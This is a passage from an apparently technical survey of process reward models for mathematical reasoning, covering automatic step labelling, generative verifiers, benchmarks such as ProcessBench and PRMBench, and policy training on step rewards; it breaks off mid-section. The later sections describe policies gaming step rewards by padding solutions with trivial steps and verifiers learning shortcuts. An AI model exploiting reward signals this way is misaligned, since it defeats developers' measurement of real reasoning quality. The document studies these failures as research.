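Wang, Li and colleagues checked their labels by annotating 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, which they attribute to false positives. The labels they trained on were probably less accurate, because they used a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight rollouts, and many of the problems were harder. The completer also did worse when they removed the test questions from its training data, so rollout labels may be less reliable on unfamiliar problems.

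The resulting PRM was still useful for choosing answers. When it selected from 256 solutions to each MATH problem, it beat an ORM by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points across three generators. It also beat a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest this was because their dataset was four times as large and because the human labels described GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models they tested.

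Rollouts take a lot of computation, since labeling a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step requires 80 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents OmegaPRM, a method that needs fewer completions because it uses binary search to find only the first error. If an eight-step solution goes wrong at step seven, OmegaPRM first runs rollouts from the end of step four. One succeeds, so the method treats the first four steps as correct and tests step six. One succeeds again, so it tests step seven, where all the rollouts fail. With eight rollouts at each point, the search takes 24 completions, while testing every step takes 64. For $M$ steps and $k$ rollouts per test, the number of completions grows as $k \log M$ instead of $kM$.

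The search works only if rollouts correctly show whether the steps before them contain an error. If one rollout recovers from a mistake at step seven and reaches the right answer, the search wrongly marks step eight as the error. If all eight rollouts fail after a sound step four, the search moves to the first half of the solution, which contains no error.

OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts in a tree, so that it can search them for errors in turn. It gives priority to rollouts that ended in a wrong answer even though most others from the same point succeeded. Each rollout $r$ from a point $s$ gets a priority score

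$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(s)}\,\beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

where $\mathrm{MC}(s)$ is the share of successful rollouts from $s$, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $L$ are constants. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first factor is 0.93 for a point with 90% success and 0.54 for one with 10%. The second factor penalises long rollouts. A further term favours points that the search has rarely visited. The idea resembles OpenAI's selection of convincing wrong answers for its labellers, with the completer's success rate in place of a PRM's score.

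Luo and colleagues collected 1.5 million step labels in this way. A PRM trained on them, combined with weighted voting over many samples, raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Voting alone would have produced part of that gain.

### Asking a model to judge the steps

A judge model reads the problem and the solution and labels each step as correct or incorrect. The labels depend on the judge detecting errors, not on whether a completer can finish the problem, so a sound step on a hard problem need not be labeled incorrect.

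Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 sampled solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels. They trained two more PRMs, one on the Math-Shepherd data and one on OpenAI's human labels. Their main test was ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. The two middle columns below give those accuracies for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the benchmark's four problem sets.

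| Source of step labels | Training examples | First error found | Sound solutions accepted | Average F1, all four sets | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

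The PRM trained on human labels detected errors best and used the smallest dataset. The PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels rejected almost half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, as one would expect if many correct steps on hard problems were labeled bad in its training data. On grade-school problems, which completers can usually finish, the same PRM had the highest F1 of the four, 74.0 against 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. The judge-trained PRM rarely rejected correct work but missed most errors.

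The methods rank differently in the best-of-8 column, where their scores span a much narrower range and all fall below the 66.2% from majority voting. Best-of-8 scoring gives full credit for a right answer reached through a wrong step, and rollout labels tend to reward such solutions too. On 259 Omni-MATH solutions of this kind, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 1.2%, compared with 28.2% for the one trained on human labels.

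Rollouts and judges fail for different reasons, so Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which both placed the first error at the same step, about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on this smaller set clearly outperformed one trained on all the rollout labels and did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Soft and hard rollout labels performed about equally well on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were much better on the filtered data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the many fully correct steps that have soft labels below 1, which blurs the line between correct and incorrect. Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

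The released models were trained on the 1.5 million examples that remained after filtering three million. The 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an average F1 of 73.5 and located 56% of the errors in the 259 solutions with right answers. The judge scored an F1 of 61.2 when prompted to do the same task, so its accuracy did not limit the PRM's. It is unclear how much of the PRM's performance comes from filtering, because its training set was also more than four times as large as the filtered set in the smaller experiment.

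Requiring the two sources to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors that both make. If a completer corrects a subtle mistake in an earlier step and the judge overlooks that mistake, both label the step "correct" and it stays in the data.

### Extracting step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train an ORM whose score can be divided among the steps. The ORM is itself a complete language model, $\pi_\theta$, and the score of a solution $y$ depends on how much more probable it is under that model than under a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

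$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. Training needs only outcome labels. In one version, a sigmoid turns $r(y)$ into a probability that the answer is right, and the usual classification loss raises $r$ for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training on pairs of better and worse answers, uses the same ratio.

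A language model's probability for a whole solution is the product of its probabilities for each step, given the steps before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$r(y) = \sum_{t} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The term $r_t$ is the implicit reward for step $t$. If the reference model gives a step a probability of 0.2 and the trained model gives it 0.1, the reward is $\beta \log 0.5$, or about −0.035 at $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used.

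Splitting a sum into terms does not by itself make each term a meaningful reward. The justification comes from what the running total represents. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ terms. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The expectation is over every way in which the reference model might finish the solution from step $t$. To see why this holds, note that $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is just $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. This ratio is the ratio for the steps so far multiplied by the ratio for the continuation $c$. The first factor is the same for every continuation, and the second averages to 1:

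$$\sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid y_{\le t})} = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid y_{\le t}) = 1$$

Only the ratio for the steps so far remains, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $q_t$.

For example, suppose the steps so far are twice as probable under the trained model as under the reference model, and two continuations are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios for the two complete solutions are 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Their average is 2, which equals the ratio for the steps so far.

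The running total is therefore a kind of average over possible endings, which the rollout method has to estimate by sampling. The step reward $r_t = q_t - q_{t-1}$ is how much step $t$ raised or lowered that average. The exponential gives high-scoring endings more weight, so for a fixed scoring function $r$, the average lies between the plain mean, which corresponds to a soft rollout label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard one.

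This is an algebraic identity, so it holds even for a badly trained model. It relates $q_t$ to the model's own score for complete solutions, which may differ from their actual correctness. Even with accurate scores, $r_t$ would measure how a step changes the solution's prospects of success, as rollouts do, not whether the step is valid. Outcome training also constrains only the total for each solution. If a wrong three-step solution should score −1, step rewards of −1, 0, 0 and of 0, 0, −1 give the same loss. The model can learn where the penalty belongs only from other solutions that contain similar steps and end differently.

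In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, implicit PRMs chose answers about as well as a rollout-trained PRM or better. The researchers trained on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and tested on MATH with three generators. Averaged over several sample sizes, the DPO version reached 50.4% and the classification version 48.4%, compared with 47.8% for their reproduction of Math-Shepherd, the rollout method, on the same data. The rollout method took about 39 times as much computation as the classification version. Adding rollout labels to the DPO version did not improve results, though they caution that the labels were noisy and that there may be a better way to use them. Some of the ability was present before this training, since ranking solutions by their probability under the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already gave 45.8%.

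Those results all concern final answers, and implicit rewards do much worse at locating errors. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained an implicit PRM on 197,000 outcome-labelled solutions, and it scored only 41.5 on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues found that two public implicit PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so the models were partly acting as ORMs. The official Math-Shepherd PRM, trained on rollouts, had the same tendency.

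*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other methods that infer step rewards from indirect evidence. FreePRM, for instance, assigns provisional labels to steps based on whether the final answer was right. PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, uses implicit rewards to reward a policy's individual tokens.

### Reward models that write out their checks

The PRMs described so far give each step a number without any written reasoning. A generative PRM first writes a check of the step in ordinary language and then outputs a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". Developers can use the probability the model assigns to "correct" as a score. They can also use more computation on a hard case by sampling several checks and combining the verdicts, or by making the model check its work again.

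Simply prompting a reasoning model to label steps has drawbacks. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few words in the instructions could shift the F1 score by three or four points. Some models ignored the given solution and solved the problem from scratch. Others repeated themselves until they hit the length limit without reaching a verdict.

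Their remedy, ThinkPRM, uses a short round of training on good examples. They had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from OpenAI's human-labelled dataset, and kept a check only if it was in the right format, was not too long and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped after keeping 1,000 checks, which covered about 8,000 step labels. Training even the largest model on these checks took four and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

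In one example, ThinkPRM checks the claim that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves its surface area unchanged. It works out that the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones, and accepts the step. An ordinary PRM would return only a score, so a reader could not tell whether it had accounted for the new faces.

The 14-billion-parameter version used about 1% of the labels in the human dataset, yet scored up to eight F1 points higher on ProcessBench than an ordinary PRM built on the same model and trained on the entire dataset. It also did better on physics questions and programming problems, although its training data covered only mathematics. The small number of labels is a little misleading because the starting model could already reason at length. Much of the training taught it to finish its checks and present them in a usable form.

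The filter uses only verdicts, so a check that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason can pass, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some such checks may remain in the data. Outcome supervision has the same problem, with the final answer in place of the step label. DeepSeekMath-V2, a system for writing and verifying proofs, addresses this problem with a meta-verifier that checks whether the reported flaws are real.

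GenPRM has the same general design. According to Fan and colleagues, it also learned from checks written by a large reasoning model, and its developers filtered them with rollouts. In their comparison, the 32-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 77.6 on ProcessBench, and the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored 59.1. The models also differ in size and training data, so the gap does not show that rollouts filter better than human labels.

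### Teaching step checks through the final verdict

Fan and colleagues went further and trained a generative PRM without any examples of correct step checking. Their method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), gives the model a problem and a solution. The model writes out its reasoning, labels every step of the solution and predicts whether its final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct according to the answer key and 0 otherwise. The step labels have no effect on the reward.

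For each solution, the model produces a group of responses, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If six of eight responses give the right verdict, those six have an advantage of +0.25 and the other two have −0.75. The learning algorithm, GRPO, applies a response's advantage to all of its tokens, including the reasoning and the step labels. If every response gives the same verdict, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that solution.

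One solution in the paper gives zero raised to an enormous power as 1, citing the rule that any positive number to the power zero is 1. A response that checks this line will probably identify the reversed rule and mark the answer wrong, while one that skims it may approve the solution. Over many problems, careful checking produces correct verdicts more often, so training makes careful checking more common.

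Fan and colleagues support this intuition with an inequality. Let $Z$ be the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, and $R$ what the model has already worked out internally before it starts writing. If the verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) \;-\; H_b(P_e) \;-\; H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning contains about the step labels beyond what was in $R$. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty left by errors in the verdict, and $H(D \mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even if the step labels were known. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely at first, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits. If knowing the step labels would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty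 about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If it would leave 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

The guarantee is weak even in the favourable case. The outcome is binary, so the right-hand side of the inequality is at most 1 bit, while finding the first error among ten steps, or confirming there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. A model could satisfy the inequality by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without locating any mistake. The claim that TIPS teaches models to find errors therefore depends on the experiments.

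Fan and colleagues got strong results by training small Qwen3 models on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, they also trained PRMs with competing methods, including SCAN, which tries to reduce the noise in rollout labels.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Source of supervision | ProcessBench F1 |
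|---|---|---|
| None, prompted as a judge | None | 63.8 |
| SCAN | Rollouts | 61.7 |
| Implicit PRM, 197,000 solutions | Final answers | 41.5 |
| TIPS, 3,200 solutions | Final answers | 77.7 |

The model did slightly better as an untrained judge than as a PRM trained on rollouts, which suggests that writing out the reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the methods. In a further test that supports this, Fan and colleagues told the model to output labels without reasoning, and TIPS training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning.

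They also tested whether TIPS simply makes models better at solving problems, which would help them recognise wrong answers, and found that it didn't. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score stayed at 53.3% on one recent competition and fell from 36.4% to 31.8% on another. Training the same model to solve problems left its ProcessBench score about the same, at 62.8. Two annotators with doctoral-level training also read the model's checks of 60 solutions. It had located the first error correctly in 47, and its explanation was accurate in 38 of those.

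Rewarding only the final verdict can also fail to teach a model to check steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained this way, quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it found a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions. A version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning improved on both measures and kept those gains. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter, which requires no step labels.

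The method also works less well when the outcome depends only loosely on the steps. On tasks where AI agents search for information or use tools, TIPS raised accuracy in locating the first error by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and one model got worse on one task. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even if every step it did take was correct.

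Right answers reached through wrong reasoning cause a similar problem in mathematics. A checker gets no reward if it spots the mistake in the pen-and-pad solution and concludes that the answer is wrong, but it gets the full reward if it misses the mistake. The TIPS prompt allows a model to mark a step wrong and the final answer right, but the model earns no extra reward for finding such errors. If they were common in the training data, TIPS could teach a model to overlook them.

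### What automatic labels still depend on

Rollout methods need an answer key and a completer that can sometimes solve the problem. Implicit rewards and TIPS need no completer, but they learn from outcome labels, which came from known answers in the mathematical experiments. ThinkPRM needs human step labels to filter its training examples. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that rollouts could replace those labels, but this would again require an answer key. When nobody knows the answer, only a judge model can label steps, and it must be able to find the errors without help.

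That is also where its mistakes are hardest to detect. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. A judge trained on data similar to the policy's may accept a false lemma that the policy wrote. *ScalePRM* (2025) aims to train PRMs without ground truth by using more computation for verification, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also seeks to remove the need for labels. Repeated checks can average out random errors, but not errors that all the checks share.

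## Measuring whether step-level judgments are correct

Researchers often test a PRM by best-of-N accuracy, the share of problems on which its top-ranked solution has the right final answer. That suits a developer who only wants right answers, but it is a poor measure of how well the PRM judges steps. A PRM can approve every false step in seven wrong solutions and still choose the eighth, correct one if it gives low scores to the last lines of the wrong ones.

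Zhang and colleagues compared a PRM and an ORM, each with 72 billion parameters. The two were almost equal at choosing the best of eight solutions, with the PRM averaging 69.3% on seven benchmarks and the ORM 68.9%. But the PRM was much better at finding the first error in a solution, scoring 78.3 on ProcessBench to the ORM's 38.9. Testing only best-of-8 accuracy would have missed this difference.

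The same gap appears within a single model. TIPS raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score by about 25 points, but Fan and colleagues found that its best-of-8 accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Room for improvement was limited because only 78.1% of the problems had a right answer among the eight solutions.

The last step can also dominate the ranking. When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score largely decides its rank, and several public PRMs often give the last step the lowest score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) ranks solutions by the PRM's score for the last step alone, so its best-of-N results are even weaker evidence about the earlier steps.

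### ProcessBench: finding the first error

A direct test compares a model's verdicts with labels on the steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half of the solutions in each set have the right final answer. The models break lines in different places, so the researchers had another model divide the text into steps of more even size.

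Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise then marked the earliest error, which could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. They hesitated over the harder problems, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded a solution if no three of the five chose the same step, which contributed to an overall discard rate of about 30%.

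A model scores a hit on a flawed solution only if it names the same first wrong step as the annotators. Flagging the step before or after counts as a miss. If $a$ is the percentage of flawed solutions on which it scores a hit and $b$ the percentage of sound ones it accepts, the F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels found the first error in 48.0% of flawed MATH solutions and accepted 90.1% of sound ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 2 × 48.0 × 90.1 / (48.0 + 90.1) = 62.6. Using the harmonic mean matters most for a model that approves nearly everything. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted every sound GSM8K solution but found the first error in only 7.7% of flawed ones. Its F1 is 14.3, whereas a plain average would be 53.9.

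Some PRMs, such as Skywork-PRM-7B, output scores with no natural cut-off between right and wrong steps, so the tester has to choose one. Zheng and colleagues used the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K. Using the best cut-off for Omni-MATH instead raised Skywork-PRM-7B's F1 only from 21.0 to 23.1, so a bad cut-off does not explain its low score.

### PRMBench: errors planted on purpose

For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o introduce particular kinds of error into correct solutions from OpenAI's PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels in nine categories, including contradictions between steps, theorems used where they do not apply, missing conditions and redundant steps. One category contains only correct alternative solutions, to test whether a model rejects unfamiliar methods. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the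 changes to be correct.

Models must judge every step, and the PRMScore combines their F1 scores for right and wrong steps. Random guessing scores 50. People scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 cases, while the best models, o1-mini and an early Gemini reasoning model, scored 68.8, though o1-mini's score covers only 394 cases. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2 overall, with 78.6 on confident false statements but only 50.4 on redundant steps. Training a PRM to judge correctness does not teach it to reject true but unnecessary steps, so part of its shortfall comes from the benchmark counting those steps as errors.

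Many PRMs were biased towards accepting steps. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, for example, accepted 95% of the correct steps but caught only 13% of the wrong ones. Song and colleagues also tested seven PRMs with best-of-8, and their average accuracies ranged from 72.7% to 75.1%. The rank correlation between these accuracies and PRMScore was −0.05, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMScore of the seven but the second-highest best-of-8 accuracy.

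PRMBench plants errors in solutions from PRM800K, which is a problem when comparing PRMs trained on that dataset with others. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore leaves out every PRM trained on PRM800K when it reports PRMBench scores. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) is a later test in the style of PRMBench that groups errors by reasoning pattern.

### Trained reward models against general models

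Researchers can run the same tests on general language models by prompting them to criticise the solution step by step. The table gives F1 scores on the easiest and hardest parts of ProcessBench and the average over all four parts. The first four rows date from ProcessBench's release in December 2024. The Qwen PRM followed a month later, and the last three rows come from Fan and colleagues' 2026 comparison.

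| Judge | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | Prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompted | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | Prompted | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
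| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Generative PRM | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |

At release, prompted models clearly outperformed PRMs. Zheng and colleagues attributed much of the PRMs' weakness to rollout labels, since the PRM trained on human labels did much better than the other public ones. By 2026 a trained model with only four billion parameters had overtaken two much newer general models, though not o1-mini. The trained model is a generative PRM, in effect a critic with extra training, so the categories of PRM and critic now partly overlap.

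The comparison also depends on how much the general model is allowed to reason. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 scored 72.7 on ProcessBench with extended reasoning off and 80.1 with it on. Gemini-3.8-flash gained only one point, from 83.4 to 84.4. Neither 2026 study includes the strongest models of late 2026, so prompted models may now do better than these figures.

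### Wrong reasoning behind right answers

Solutions with correct final answers contain reasoning errors more often as problems get harder. In ProcessBench, annotators found an error in 3.5% of such solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. These rates cover only solutions that came from open models from 2024 and whose labels met the agreement rule, so they may not apply to current models.

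Some PRMs are much worse at finding an error when the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues' figures for MATH imply that a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located the first error in about 21% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% of those with right answers. Their 72-billion-parameter PRM did about equally well on both, at about 74% and 77%. Filtering its training data by agreement between rollouts and a judge may have removed many of the labels that reward lucky answers. It still failed to locate the error in about 35% of the Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

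### From school mathematics to science

Every judge in the table scores lower on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones. Skywork-PRM-7B drops 50 points, the PRM trained on human labels drops 24, and the TIPS model drops less than 10. The human labels covered only MATH problems, so the PRM trained on them learned something that applies to harder mathematics.

Transfer to other subjects is weaker. OpenAI's test on 234 exam questions included physics and chemistry, but it measured only how well answers were chosen. Sun and colleagues tested error-finding directly on 3,595 solutions to questions in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. Fifteen models wrote the solutions, and annotators with bachelor's degrees marked the first error. The scoring rule is the same as in ProcessBench.

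| Judge | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average |
|---|---|---|
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B, trained beyond mathematics) | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5, extended reasoning | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, extended reasoning | 84.4 | 64.4 |

The LSR-Ben solutions average 13.7 steps, against 7.1 in ProcessBench, and a longer solution gives a model more chances to name the wrong step. Length cannot explain the whole drop in scores, because the general models judged the same long solutions and lost only about 20 points, roughly half as many as the two mathematical PRMs. VersaPRM nearly matches a mathematical PRM nine times its size, which suggests that the subjects in the training data matter.

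Process reward models (PRMs) and general models also make different kinds of mistakes. On flawed solutions, the four best PRMs accepted the first error 53% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the four best general models. The PRMs were worst at errors of knowledge, such as a false claim about biology, and missed 67% of them. General models more often flagged a correct step before reaching the real error. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning did this in 42% of flawed solutions, so a developer who used it to filter training data would lose a lot of correct work.

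Results are more favourable when the errors are planted. On a science version of PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 73.7 in biology and 71.4 in chemistry, compared with 68.2 in mathematics, although the average PRM did slightly worse in science than in mathematics. GPT-4o inserted these errors on request, and they may be easier to recognise than the errors models make unprompted.

Errors in agent transcripts also remain hard to find. After TIPS training, the best of Fan and colleagues' models identified the first error in 49.1% of the transcripts tested. None of these benchmarks covers law or medicine, where judging a step would require the kind of specialist knowledge that PRMs handle worst.

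### Reasoning that corrects itself

Suppose a model solving the pen-and-pad problem first writes 4 × 6 = 24, using the wrong price and leaving out the pads, then corrects both mistakes and gets 12 + 12 = 24. The first step is wrong, but the final argument does not rely on it. Labeling that stops at the first error would still mark the whole solution as flawed.

Rollout labels fail in the other direction, because a false step is labeled "good" when a rollout corrects it and reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to check whether a later step explicitly corrects the one being judged, and excludes such successes from the count. If every success depended on such a correction, none would be counted, and the false step would correctly be labeled "bad".

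*AbductionBench* (2026) separates false claims the model never notices from those it recognises and abandons. The judge needs to see the whole solution, because only the later steps show whether a mistake was repaired. A PRM that scores each step as the policy writes it doesn't have that information. Yang and colleagues label some steps as ending an earlier error. They also depend on a language model for their labels, and acknowledge that the model's ability limits the labels' accuracy.

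Finding phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" in a solution doesn't show that the correction is right. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people with master's degrees or doctorates label 1,236 solutions, averaging about 4,400 tokens, in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. About 68% of the models' reflections on their own work were useless. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at AIME competition problems and found that a single early correction was often compatible with correct reasoning. Serious reversals that persisted and clustered late were more common in failed attempts.

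He and colleagues also tested judges on their long solutions. GPT-4-turbo was best at identifying the faulty sections, with an F1 of 40.8, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 29.2. The PRM did worse on code (23.8) than on mathematics (29.6). These scores are not comparable with ProcessBench scores, because the judge had to find every faulty section and F1 here balances missed errors against false alarms. The PRM results also depend on a crude cut-off that flagged any section scoring more than one standard deviation below the average. DeepSeek-R1 was 36% worse at criticising its own solutions than those of other models.

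### How far the labels can be trusted

All of these scores measure agreement with labels, and the labels are least certain on the hardest problems. In ProcessBench, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions that the researchers kept, but on only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with errors. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, particularly on olympiad problems. A perfect judge might therefore score below 100, and small differences between the top models' scores may not show which model judges better.

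In one PRMBench example, a judge can be marked wrong for accepting a correct formula. The solution needs a product of sines, and the planted error is a detour through the formula for a sum of sines. The labels mark the whole detour as wrong, including a line that states the formula correctly: $\sin a + \sin b = 2\sin\frac{a+b}{2}\cos\frac{a-b}{2}$. Gemini gave this line its highest score, which counts as a mistake. The line is true but doesn't help solve the problem, so whether it is an error depends on how "error" is defined.

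The scores support the claim that, on mathematics problems with known solutions, the best judges can locate most of the errors that experts agree on. The case for process supervision also depends on how well it works on problems that people find hard to judge, and the tests provide the least evidence about those. The ProcessBench annotators had reference solutions, and the discarded 30% probably included many of the hardest cases. The solutions being judged also come from a fixed collection, whereas a policy in training can learn to write steps that the PRM overrates.

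## Training a policy on step rewards

A developer can also use a PRM's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to write better steps, whereas choosing among finished solutions leaves it unchanged. Training places greater demands on the PRM, because the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores highest. Early results were discouraging. DeepMind's policies made slightly fewer errors when trained on ORM scores than on PRM scores. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues put the usual gain from automatically labelled PRMs over ORMs at 1 to 2%.

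### From step scores to policy updates

Policy-gradient methods sample solutions, then raise or lower the probability of each step according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better it was than the alternatives:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the problem plus the steps so far, $a_t$ is the next step and $A_t$ is its advantage. With only an outcome reward, GRPO gives every step in a solution the same advantage, based on how the solution's reward compares with the rewards of other solutions to the same problem.

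A PRM supplies a separate reward $r_t$ for each step. Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward plus all the later ones:

$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. They still count because an early step, such as a good choice of variable, may help only much later.

Summing step rewards gives the policy an incentive to pad. Suppose a PRM scores a solution's five sound steps at 0.9 each, for a total of 4.5. Another solution has twenty trivial steps, such as restatements of the question, also scored at 0.9 each, and one wrong step scored at 0.1, for a total of 18.1. If these are the only two samples, their average is 11.3, so training makes the padded, wrong solution more likely and the sound one less likely. With $\gamma = 1$ and ten of the trivial steps after it, the wrong step itself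 gets a credit of 9.1, about twice that of the first step in the sound solution.

None of the PRM's scores in this example is unreasonable, and ranking the two solutions by their minimum score would correctly put the sound one (0.9) above the padded one (0.1). Testing the PRM on error-finding or best-of-N accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem.

Rewarding the logarithm of each score, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, also restores the right order. The totals become −0.53 for the five sound steps and −4.41 for the padded solution. But every step now lowers the total, so training can favor solutions with too few steps. For example, a single-step answer with a score of 0.5 gets −0.69, which is higher than the −0.74 for seven careful steps at 0.9 each.

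### How policies exploit step scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on OpenAI's human step labels. When they used it to choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, the chosen answer was right for 62.6% of problems, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. But when they trained a policy to maximize the sum of the PRM's scores, training collapsed almost at once.

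One of their training samples, a nine-step attempt to rotate a complex number, shows why. The first three steps only plan the solution. This PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. The last column shows the credit under PURE, their proposed fix.

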